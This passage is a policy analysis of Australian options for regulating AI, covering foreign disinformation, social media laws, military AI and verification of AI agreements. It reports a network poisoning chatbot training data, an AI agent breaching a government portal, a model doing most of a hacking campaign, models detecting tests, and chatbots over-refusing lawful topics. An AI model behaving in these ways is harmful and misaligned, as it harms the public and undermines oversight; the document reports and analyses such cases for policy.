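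Chatbots may offer a way around the distribution problem. Pravda, the Russian network behind the Pravda Australia website, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The articles seem to have been intended more for chatbots than for people. Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time (*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). That is about twice the rate in the later Australian test, but neither test shows how often the claims reach ordinary users.

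### What defenders gain from AI

McCartney told the committee that AI could help agencies detect threats, analyse large amounts of material and respond faster. A police analyst who found a suspicious page could use AI to search thousands of others for the same wording in several languages. Operators who have AI rephrase every post make that search harder, but they often reuse names, images and web addresses, which the analyst can also search for.

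AI companies can help by watching for abuse and sharing information with each other. In October 2025 OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had already banned, as it explained in a second report titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Australia has no comparable view of what foreign operators ask a model to do, so it depends on the companies to share what they find. The duties planned for frontier AI companies cover incidents and serious risks, and legislators could specify in the bill whether a foreign government's use of a model against Australians counts as either.

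Bans and refusals have a limited effect. In October 2025 the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but within weeks the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Musser's cost model suggests a reason, which is that even ideal monitoring adds less than 250,000 dollars to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign once an open model performs 90 per cent as well as a company's best.

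Measures aimed at the audience do not depend on which model the operator uses. In the conspiracy experiments, a later correction reversed the damage, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a small amount of teaching about AI also helped. Like the propaganda, both measures work only if people see them.

Of Wong's three claims, "cheaper" has the best support, at least for text and images rather than whole operations. AI also makes production faster, but building a fake institution that people trust still takes months. Interference is harder to recognise for readers and editors, and for police trying to work out who is paying, but less so for an AI company whose own model the operators are using. The evidence that foreign governments have used AI to change many people's minds is weak, so Australia would probably gain more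 from tracing accounts, money and operators than from trying to identify AI-written posts.

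## Whether Australia can regulate AI as it regulated social media

Wong gave the Senate two examples of Australia helping to shape the international order: non-proliferation and online safety. An article on the Lowy Institute's website, published that day before she spoke, made the case from online safety more fully than she did. It appeared in *The Interpreter*, which carries contributors' own views, so the argument is not the institute's official position. It has five steps:

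1. Using a technology is different from controlling how it develops. Even if Trump taxed data centres abroad, Australians could still use American models, but they would lose the jobs and infrastructure.
2. AI companies are counting on growth in wealthy countries like Australia, so those countries can attach conditions to entering their markets.
3. Local governments can use zoning and permits to place requirements on data centres.
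4. A company may ignore one country's concerns, but it would struggle to ignore a whole bloc's.
5. Australia has already done this with social media companies, and other countries see it as a leader.

The point about permits is true but limited. Data centres were an issue in the Victorian state election, so politicians there had a reason to be strict. But a planning authority normally deals with noise, water and land, and has no obvious power to refuse a data centre because it would run an untested AI model. The argument therefore rests mainly on market access, and Australia's social media laws are the best evidence of what that can achieve.

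### Four laws

| Law | What companies must do | Maximum penalty (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| News payment code, 2021 | Bargain with publishers over payment for news, or let an arbitrator choose between the two sides' offers | 10 million or more, depending on the company's gain and its turnover in Australia |
| Online Safety Act, 2021 | Remove certain harmful material on order, answer the eSafety Commissioner's questions and follow industry codes | 54.6 million for breaking a code |
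| Minimum age of 16, in force since December 2025 | Take reasonable steps to stop under-16s having accounts | 49.5 million when the law took effect |
| Digital duty of care, passed in November 2026 | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks to users | 109 million or 5 per cent of global revenue |

### Payments for news

The news payment code is the clearest test of whether a company will withdraw services over regulation. In January 2021 Google told a Senate committee that it would withdraw its search engine from Australia if the draft code became law. The next month Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week, and also took down the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services. The government then softened the bill by requiring the Treasurer to consider a company's voluntary deals before applying the code to it, and Facebook restored news.

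Google stayed, and for a while the threat of applying the code was enough to get both companies to sign deals with publishers. A Treasury review counted more than 30 agreements in the first year. Rod Sims, the former head of the competition regulator, put their value at over 200 million dollars a year. The Treasurer never formally applied the code to either company, so no arbitrator set a price and no court imposed a fine.

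In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta responded by blocking news there indefinitely. Meta could escape the Australian code in the same way, by dropping news, the one feature the code covered. In December 2024 the government responded by announcing a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, with a discount for those that paid publishers. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) lists a revised version of the charge among the government's recent technology measures.

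### The eSafety Commissioner in court

The eSafety office opened in 2015 to deal with the online bullying of children. It can now demand information and order services to remove material such as intimate images posted without consent, usually within 24 hours. In 2023 it fined X 610,500 dollars for not properly answering questions about child abuse material. X argued that eSafety had sent the questions to Twitter Inc., which had since ceased to exist in a merger, but X lost in the Federal Court and again on appeal. In May 2026 the court ordered X to pay a fine and legal costs, according to The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*.

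eSafety did worse in a 2024 case that has more bearing on AI. A teenager had stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, and eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X hid them from users in Australia but left them up elsewhere. Australians could still watch by using a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. eSafety wanted X to take the posts down worldwide. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order to that effect, partly because Australia would have been deciding what people in other countries could see, and eSafety dropped the case.

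eSafety most recently sued the messaging service Telegram for allegedly failing to detect and remove videos of terrorist executions and mass shootings. On the day eSafety announced that case, Google said it would add age checks to its app store. Companies sometimes change their products without a court order, but those that fight can delay complying for years.

### The under-16 ban after three months

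The minimum age has the best evidence of the four, because eSafety began a two-year study before the law took effect. Researchers surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children in late 2025 and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. Most of the results below come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), but the figure for use without an account comes from eSafety's announcement of the study (2026).

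| Share of children aged 10 to 15, or of their parents | Before the law (%) | Three months after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9 | 81.5 |
| Children who say most kids their age use it | 85.1 | 74.0 |
| Children who say kids without it are missing out | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| Parents unaware that their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3 | 33.3 |

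The platforms had closed about 5 million accounts by March, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*. That is more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been spare or unused. The share of children with an account fell by only about a fifth.

Other sources are less encouraging. EMARKETER's *70% of Australian minors still use social media* (2026) gives its figure in the title, and Pursuit's *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents* mentions studies in which 85 per cent of children were getting around the ban. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The law only bans accounts, so a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without one.

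Most of the children who kept their accounts did so easily. Half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer had used VPNs. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, told a Senate hearing in May that one app let children repeat a failed age scan 24 times a day.

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, which is unsurprising when most of those with accounts still had them. The share of children using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6 per cent before the law to 21.8 per cent after. The drop in parents' awareness is an unwelcome side effect. The shift in what children think their friends are doing is more encouraging, since much of the pressure to join comes from other children.

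These results are early, and the law took effect for every Australian child on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, when more of them would normally have had accounts. The law may therefore have had a slightly larger effect than the table shows.

No platform had paid a fine by May 2026. eSafety must show that a company failed to take reasonable steps. Its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that this requires more than showing that some children still have accounts. eSafety has to examine which steps were available, how well they worked and what they cost. In October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hutchinson's (2026) *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*. The House of Representatives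 had passed a bill in July to double the fines and widen eSafety's powers, and a Senate committee backed it in August.

Snap said it had blocked 450,000 accounts. Meta argued that app stores or phones should check ages instead. Reddit and a campaign group called the Digital Freedom Project each challenged the law in the High Court, which set aside two days in its November 2026 sittings for the cases. Both argue that the law burdens the freedom of political communication, which the court has found to be implied in Australia's constitution.

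### Who copied Australia

Wong's claim was about shaping the international order, and the age limit has done much better by that measure. Indonesia has begun enforcing a limit of 16. France's Senate has backed a limit of 15 and Austria plans one of 14, according to Particle News' *Australia targets major platforms over under 16 social media ban failures*. Britain is moving the same way. When Anika Wells, the communications minister, introduced the duty of care, she listed countries taking similar steps, including Gabon and the Czech Republic.

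Many of these governments acted before anyone had measured whether the Australian law worked. They copied a rule that is easy to explain and popular with parents, about two-thirds of whom supported it in both of eSafety's surveys. A government can also announce an age limit without employing engineers. A rule that companies must test frontier models will probably spread more slowly, even if it works better, because it requires people who can judge the tests.

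### The digital duty of care

Parliament passed the digital duty of care on 25 November, the day after Wong's address. The Senate voted for it by 36 to 23 and the House by 97 to 43. In this case Australia followed the European Union, which passed a similar law in 2022, and Britain, which passed one in 2023.

The law requires online services to look for foreseeable harms and reduce them in advance, whereas the older rules mostly dealt with material already online. Companies must assess their risks every year, including those from addictive design, and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. Users can also sue a company directly for harm, a right the Greens won in return for their votes, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

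The Greens also raised the maximum fine. The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) estimated that 5 per cent of global revenue would be about 10 billion dollars for Meta. On the same figures, the 49.5-million-dollar fine in the age-limit law equals a little over two hours of Meta's revenue. A company might treat the smaller fine as a cost of doing business, but not a fine of 10 billion dollars.

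Google warned that the bill could cut under-18s off from Gmail, according to iTnews. The law has no results to measure yet, and it may never have many, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if the Liberals win the election due in 2028.

### Where the harm happens

Australia already regulates some harms from AI as it regulates those from social media, because the duty of care applies to chatbots. If a chatbot encourages a teenager in Perth to starve herself, the harm reaches her through a service the company offers in Australia, as it would on Instagram. The company can change that service for Australian users alone.

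The Medicare portal breach was different because the agent was working for OpenAI itself, on a model that nobody could buy, so stricter settings for Australian customers would not have prevented it. To prevent such a breach, a law has to influence what a company does in its own laboratory in another country. Australian courts were reluctant to apply Australian law overseas in the case of the stabbing video, although Australia has a stronger claim when the damage is to a computer in Canberra.

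Australia can get around the legal problem through market access. It can refuse to let a company sell in Australia until the company shows that its laboratory is secure, which does not require ordering anyone in California to do anything. Australia's medicines regulator already works this way when it inspects foreign factories whose products are sold in the country.

### What a regulator can see

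An eSafety official can pose as a 13-year-old, open an account and see whether the app asks for her age. The office can also survey families. Neither method requires the company's help, but collecting the evidence still took months.

Frontier AI is harder to observe than social media. *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible* (Stark, 2026) compared the planned regulator with the social media laws and likened exploring a model to working in a dark room. A tester can ask a model thousands of questions and miss the one that would produce dangerous behaviour. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

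Australia's experience with social media suggests writing duties that are easy to check. Dates can show whether a company reported a break-in within three days, but deciding whether it took "reasonable steps" requires expert witnesses. The failure-to-prevent offence proposed after the Medicare breach also uses the phrase "reasonable steps". If parliament adopts it without further detail, the AI regulator could spend its first years gathering evidence about what was reasonable, as eSafety has done this year.

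### Whether an AI company would leave

Countries that are not enormous markets have already won some concessions from AI companies by blocking their products. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after adding privacy notices and an age check. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each banned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, over its use in making deepfakes. They lifted the bans within weeks, after promises of better safeguards. The Lowy Institute cited the Grok case in arguing for regional AI rules.

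In those cases the companies had to make a specific and fairly cheap fix. A duty to delay every new model for testing would cost them more, and instead of leaving Australia they could sell older models there. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld a new model from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation there.

Such a delay would hurt Australia more than the loss of news on Facebook did. Hospitals and banks increasingly need the best models to find weaknesses in their software, while attackers overseas would not have to wait for an Australian regulator. That is a good reason to let a company release a model while testing continues, unless early results are alarming. It also helps that the government is mostly asking for security, reporting and access for evaluators, which a company can provide without changing its product for each country.

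### Models that anyone can download

Social media laws work through the company that runs the service. If eSafety finds a child's account on Snapchat, Snap can close it. But an open-weight model can run on a laptop in Hobart, where its developer cannot see it, correct it or switch it off. A licensing scheme would not reach criminals who remove the model's safeguards, because they would not apply for a licence.

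The regulator could still act against Australian businesses that use an open-weight model carelessly, or ask a hosting site to take down a dangerous version. Neither step would recover the copies people already have. Market access therefore gives Australia the most leverage over the most advanced American products. Testing these frontier models can at least show defenders what criminals may soon be able to download for free, since the best open-weight models are some months behind.

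### American retaliation

In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Canada had given way two months earlier, dropping a tax on technology companies within days of Trump breaking off trade talks.

Australia has so far kept regulating despite American objections. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reported that the American ambassador, David Brat, said the day before the duty of care became law that it would "impose disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies". Australia can risk American retaliation more easily than Canada because it sends only a small share of its exports to the United States. But it depends on America much more for defence and for the chips in its data centres, so a president could use those to punish it for an AI law.

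American courts have made Washington's complaint about social media harder to sustain. In March a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed products dangerous to young people, and Meta has since agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states. An Australian minister can say that the companies face tougher treatment in the United States. That argument does not yet work for frontier AI, because the White House has preferred voluntary promises.

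### Strength in numbers

Larger markets would have a better chance of resisting that pressure, as the Lowy Institute article argued. The European Union has roughly a sixth of the world economy, many times Australia's share. A company that meets European rules has already done much of the work of meeting similar Australian ones, so Australia could gain a good deal by accepting the EU's safety documents and its definition of an incident.

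Blocs can also back down. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying important parts of the EU's AI Act after complaints from companies and the US government. A bloc's members also have to agree on what they want. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok separately, each over a harm its voters could see. It would be harder to unite them over the internal security of an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

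### Kumar's case for staying adaptable

In his Lowy Institute article, Vikas Kumar warned against rigid AI rules and proposed judging a policy by what it leaves a country able to do next. Every technological change, he wrote, leaves behind knowledge, infrastructure and relationships, but also dependencies and habits that no longer fit. Australia cannot know whether its next problem will be a shortage of electricity, of skilled people or of access to the best models. It should therefore ask whether a policy improves the government's expertise and makes the next system easier to evaluate.

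This is a useful criterion, and a testing duty could meet it. Regulators learn by regulating. eSafety began with bullying, and eleven years later it can run a large study of families and fight several technology companies at once. An AI Safety Institute with a legal right to examine models would learn things it could not learn from strategy documents.

Kumar's worry about rigid rules is harder to answer, because flexible rules have drawbacks too. Parliament left the details of age checks out of the 2024 law so that the methods could improve. Fraser and Griffiths (2024) noted in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* that eSafety would instead write guidelines on reasonable steps. The law can adapt, as Kumar would want, but its vagueness has made it slow to enforce.

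### Regulating what Australia does not make

Australia has no large social network of its own, but other governments have copied its age limit for social media. Its regulator, eSafety, needed lawyers, investigators and researchers more than it needed a domestic platform. This experience makes the Australian Computer Society's objection that a country cannot shape a technology it cannot operate look weak.

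The objection is stronger when applied to acting on what a regulator learns. A strict reporting deadline for companies would not have made anyone in Canberra open OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sooner. If several AI developers begin sending urgent reports, someone has to be available at any hour to understand them and know which system to disconnect. The government would need people who have kept large computer systems running, and those are the workers whose jobs the society wants to keep in Australia. Australia can write the rules without them, but the reports will be much less useful.

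### Free speech

In *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), Andrew Bushnell of the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, called the new law a "censorship machine" that would reach from Instagram to ChatGPT. He objected that the duty covers nearly all online services and all users, adults included, and rests on a broad idea of foreseeable risk. If a company faces a large fine for leaving something up and none for taking it down, it will remove lawful material to be safe. A chatbot might refuse to discuss suicide with a novelist, or change the subject when someone asks about immigration.

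The government met part of this criticism before the vote by dropping a proposed power for the minister to declare new kinds of online harm and by exempting small businesses and religious organisations. Paul Budde, in Independent Australia's *Digital Duty of Care*, offered the best argument for what remained. He agreed that governments should not decide which political opinions are acceptable, but denied that free expression gives companies an unlimited right to manipulate people's attention for profit. Letting users switch off an addictive feed does not remove anyone's posts. The more than 140 academics who opposed the age limit also thought platforms should have to make their products less addictive.

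Budde's argument works less well for chatbots, because a chatbot's words are the product. A company that must reduce the risk of harm from those words will have to restrict some answers, and it will sometimes restrict too many.

Most of the duties planned for frontier AI companies raise no such problem, because securing a laboratory or reporting a break-in does not limit what anyone may say. The duty to manage "serious risks" could limit speech if a future minister decided that political persuasion was one of those risks. In 2024, Parliament refused to let a regulator police political falsehoods. It could use the AI bill to bar the new regulator from ordering changes to a model's lawful political answers.

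## Military AI and the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

Wong told the Senate that technology is "already changing how wars are fought", Information Age reported. She cited online safety and non-proliferation as proof that Australia can help shape the international response.

### Drones, targets and hackers

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest evidence for Wong's claim. Most attack drones there have a human pilot who watches a video feed, and jamming can cut the link just before impact. Some drones now carry a small computer that keeps steering towards a target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that these computers raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80. An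 army that needed five to ten drones for each hit would then need one or two. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, described both Russia and Ukraine using AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack.

The American military's Maven Smart System uses AI to sift satellite images and other intelligence and suggest targets for officers to approve. NATO bought a version in 2025. Such software saves time, but it can suggest more targets than officers can properly check.

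Hackers have handed even more of their work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded and it sometimes made up login details. This was spying, but an attacker could use the same skills to disable a power grid in wartime. In *Senate Two-minute Statement*, the Labor senator Ciccone (2026) cited a June 2026 warning from the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies that AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk.

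Wong's claim is right, although people still choose most targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls such weapons "already a reality". The definition covers a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever looks like a tank, but not one that follows a tank its pilot picked out.

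Australia is buying weapons that could move in that direction. Powell reports in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that the country is spending 1.7 billion dollars on the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine, and more than 2 billion on the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft. Both can carry out strikes, and a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile in a trial in late 2025.

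Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales, told Powell that requiring a person to approve each attack is not a complete answer. Approval needs a reliable communications link, and a force that has one could use a remotely piloted weapon instead. The problem is worse for a submarine such as the Ghost Shark, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater. On a long mission, it would often have to operate within limits its commander set in advance.

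### What Wong told the Security Council

In September 2025 Wong told the UN Security Council that AI's potential use in nuclear weapons and uncrewed systems "challenges the future of humanity". She argued that human judgement and conscience had so far restrained nuclear war, and that AI has no conscience and cannot be held accountable. She concluded that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines" (Australian Foreign Minister, *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate*, 2025).

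A 1983 incident supports Wong's argument about nuclear weapons. A Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An automated system might have passed the warning on.

The United States and China had already accepted this part of her argument in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check that promise, but neither government has an obvious reason to want software to start a nuclear war.

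Taken literally, Wong's sentence also rules out any weapon that chooses which people to kill. She called for rules and standards and supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI, but did not ask for a treaty. Australia has been more cautious in the talks that could produce one than her sentence suggests.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. The treaty's previous review conference, in 2021, also ended without agreement on binding controls (Klare 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

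Only five countries spoke more often than Australia at the March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But Powell reported that Australia, like Russia and the United States, has opposed a new binding treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

Australia has also defended the forum itself. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) contains a statement for 21 countries arguing that a process outside the Geneva group would be a step backwards. That November, after a meeting of the treaty's members was shortened to one day, Australia's *Working paper* (2025) demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics". A second *Working paper* (2025), submitted by Australia on behalf of 49 other countries, objected to attempts to exclude observers.

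In early September 2026 the Geneva group agreed on a text that describes autonomous weapons and under which countries need control and human judgement to use them lawfully. By then 76 countries wanted to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. Two of Australia's close partners disagreed about what to do next, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. New Zealand wanted a mandate to negotiate and favoured a binding treaty. Singapore replied that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the countries with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

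At the review conference in November, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and that the two countries then weakened the text during the week. At about 2 am on Saturday 21 November, the draft still said that governments would "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 am, after Russian objections, it said they would only "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions had been removed.

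*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. Australia kept the forum it wanted and faces no new binding rule. But the principle Wong had put to the Security Council was no closer to becoming law when she addressed the Senate three days later.

### Australia's record in arms control

Australia has had more success with other weapons. In the early 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and investigators found that Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment from Western companies. Many of the ingredients had ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas. Governments began to restrict such exports, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another.

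In 1985 Australia invited the main exporting countries to a meeting in Brussels, and 15 came. The Australia Group, as it became known, now has more than 40 members and also covers biological weapons. Members keep common lists of items that need an export licence and tell one another when they refuse a sale. Before approving a sale that another member has refused, a government consults that member, so that its own companies do not gain business from the refusal.

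The exporters already wanted to avoid arming Iraq and mainly needed someone to organise them, so Australia did not need to pressure anyone. It provided the chair and secretariat, and no parliament had to ratify the arrangement because it was informal.

Negotiators in Geneva had almost finished the nuclear test ban treaty in August 1996 when India blocked consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote and approved it in September by 158 to 3. When Australia bypassed this single objector, it already had a finished text and the support of all five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty has not entered into force because several of the countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

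Australia could try the same approach with autonomous weapons, but it would first have to abandon its view that a separate process is a step backwards, and it would lack American and Russian support. A group of countries made a landmine treaty without the great powers in 1997, but Swissinfo noted in September that several members have since left it.

The Canberra Commission, which Paul Keating's Labor government set up in 1995, relied on persuasion. Its members included Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, and General Lee Butler, who had commanded the American nuclear forces. The commission recommended practical steps towards abolishing nuclear weapons, such as taking missiles off alert and removing their warheads. Its members' experience made the report hard to dismiss as naive, and later disarmament proposals drew on it. But no nuclear power adopted the programme, and the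 conservative government that received the report in 1996 did little to promote it.

Australia also has influence as a uranium supplier. It has the world's largest known uranium deposits and sells only to countries that promise to use the uranium peacefully and accept inspections. It has no comparable influence over AI, because it does not make advanced chips and data centre companies can find land and electricity elsewhere.

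### Uranium and chips

Nuclear controls have worked imperfectly, but far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s. Several features of the technology and the politics helped limit their spread, and AI shares only some of those features.

| What helped | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce ingredient | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, which few companies can make but which sell by the million |
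| Facilities to count | A small number of enrichment and reprocessing plants | Large data centres are easy to see, but smaller ones look like any other |
| Inspection | Inspectors can measure material and seal containers | Inspectors would need to know what the chips had computed |
| Few legitimate buyers | Mainly power companies and laboratories | Businesses and governments of every kind |
| Agreement between rivals | Washington and Moscow wrote most of the 1968 treaty together | Washington and Beijing have agreed no limits on development |

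Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more and as much electricity as a town, which is hard to hide.

But chips become a less reliable measure each year. For decades, inspectors have used eight kilograms of plutonium as the standard for one bomb. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need about 1,250 in two years. A treaty that counted only the largest clusters would soon miss models it was meant to cover.

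The finished model is even harder to control. Its "weights" are the numbers it learns in training, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive. Someone with a fast office connection of one gigabit a second could copy the weights in a little over two hours. A thief could then run the model on rented chips, whereas a stolen bomb design is of limited use without plutonium.

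Chemical weapons are a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are, because private companies make the ingredients and sell them to many legitimate buyers. But each new batch of mustard gas requires more of an ingredient such as thiodiglycol, whereas copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing.

### Checking an AI agreement

If governments agreed to limit the training of large models, they would need a way to detect violations. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and its owner would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched the record.

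The sample could be small. Suppose a country secretly uses 1 per cent of its chips for a banned training run. If inspectors check 500 chips at random, the chance that they miss all of those chips is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent.

That calculation assumes the inspectors know about every chip. Checking registered chips will never expose a cheat who uses unregistered ones. The Center for a New American Security, another American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A register would therefore have to start at the factory, and inspectors would still have to find the chips already sold.

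In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded that governments could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, using security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. A government trying to cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent. The study also covered only projects that use thousands of high-end chips, so it offers little help with criminals who run a downloaded model on a few machines.

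The political obstacles to limiting AI may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their own weapons while stopping other countries, including each other's allies, from getting them. Limits on frontier AI would restrict the two leading powers, the United States and China. This year both declined to sign a declaration on military AI, and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Each country would be safer if all showed restraint, but fears being the only one to do so.

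### What Australia can borrow

An AI version of the 1968 treaty is therefore a poor goal for Australia at present. The comparison could also mislead people about the danger. The Lowy Institute's preview of the address predicted that Wong would treat AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons, and Reuters wrote that she would compare shaping the AI race to nuclear non-proliferation. In the passages quoted, Wong said only "non-proliferation", which includes chemical and biological weapons, and she was comparing Australia's diplomacy in the two areas, not the weapons. On that reading she has a reasonable precedent, because Australia's most durable achievement in non-proliferation is the Australia Group.

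Incident notification is the easiest nuclear practice to borrow. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later governments, including the Soviet one, adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. They were able to agree to this during the Cold War because it did not require anyone to give up a weapon. An AI agent's break-in leaves no radiation for other countries to detect, as the Medicare portal breach showed, so an AI convention would also have to require companies to look for incidents. Wong's phrase "cooperating when things go wrong", which Xinhua quoted, supports an agreement of this kind.

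Shared testing has a precedent in the nuclear test ban. From 1976, scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked on ways to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes and practised exchanging seismic data, long before their governments were willing to negotiate a treaty. When negotiations began in 1994, much of the technical work was done. Governments could likewise develop common tests for dangerous AI abilities now, and Australia already belongs to a network that does some of this. In the Reuters excerpts, Wong describes AI safety as "a shared, global endeavour", which fits this work well.

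Export coordination would be more difficult. Governments could follow the Australia Group's method by agreeing on which chips and unpublished weights need a licence, and telling one another about suspicious customers they had refused. The rules could also cover companies that rent out computing power, since a buyer who cannot import chips may rent them in another country. Australia could organise such a group and apply its rules to data centres on Australian soil. But the Australia Group began with suppliers who broadly trusted one another, and China, which is not a member, is one of the two main suppliers of AI. A group without China could slow the spread of American technology but not of Chinese models. The quoted passages of the address do not propose export controls, and Wong's welcome for foreign investment in frontier AI suggests she was not thinking of them.

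Wong's most ambitious aim is a race that does not reward "speed over prudence". This would eventually require the inspections that Shavit and Baker's group describe, because neither the United States nor China would slow down based only on the other's promise to do the same. Australia could offer its data centres for trials of the monitoring equipment, much as it hosts more than 20 of the stations and laboratories used to detect nuclear tests.
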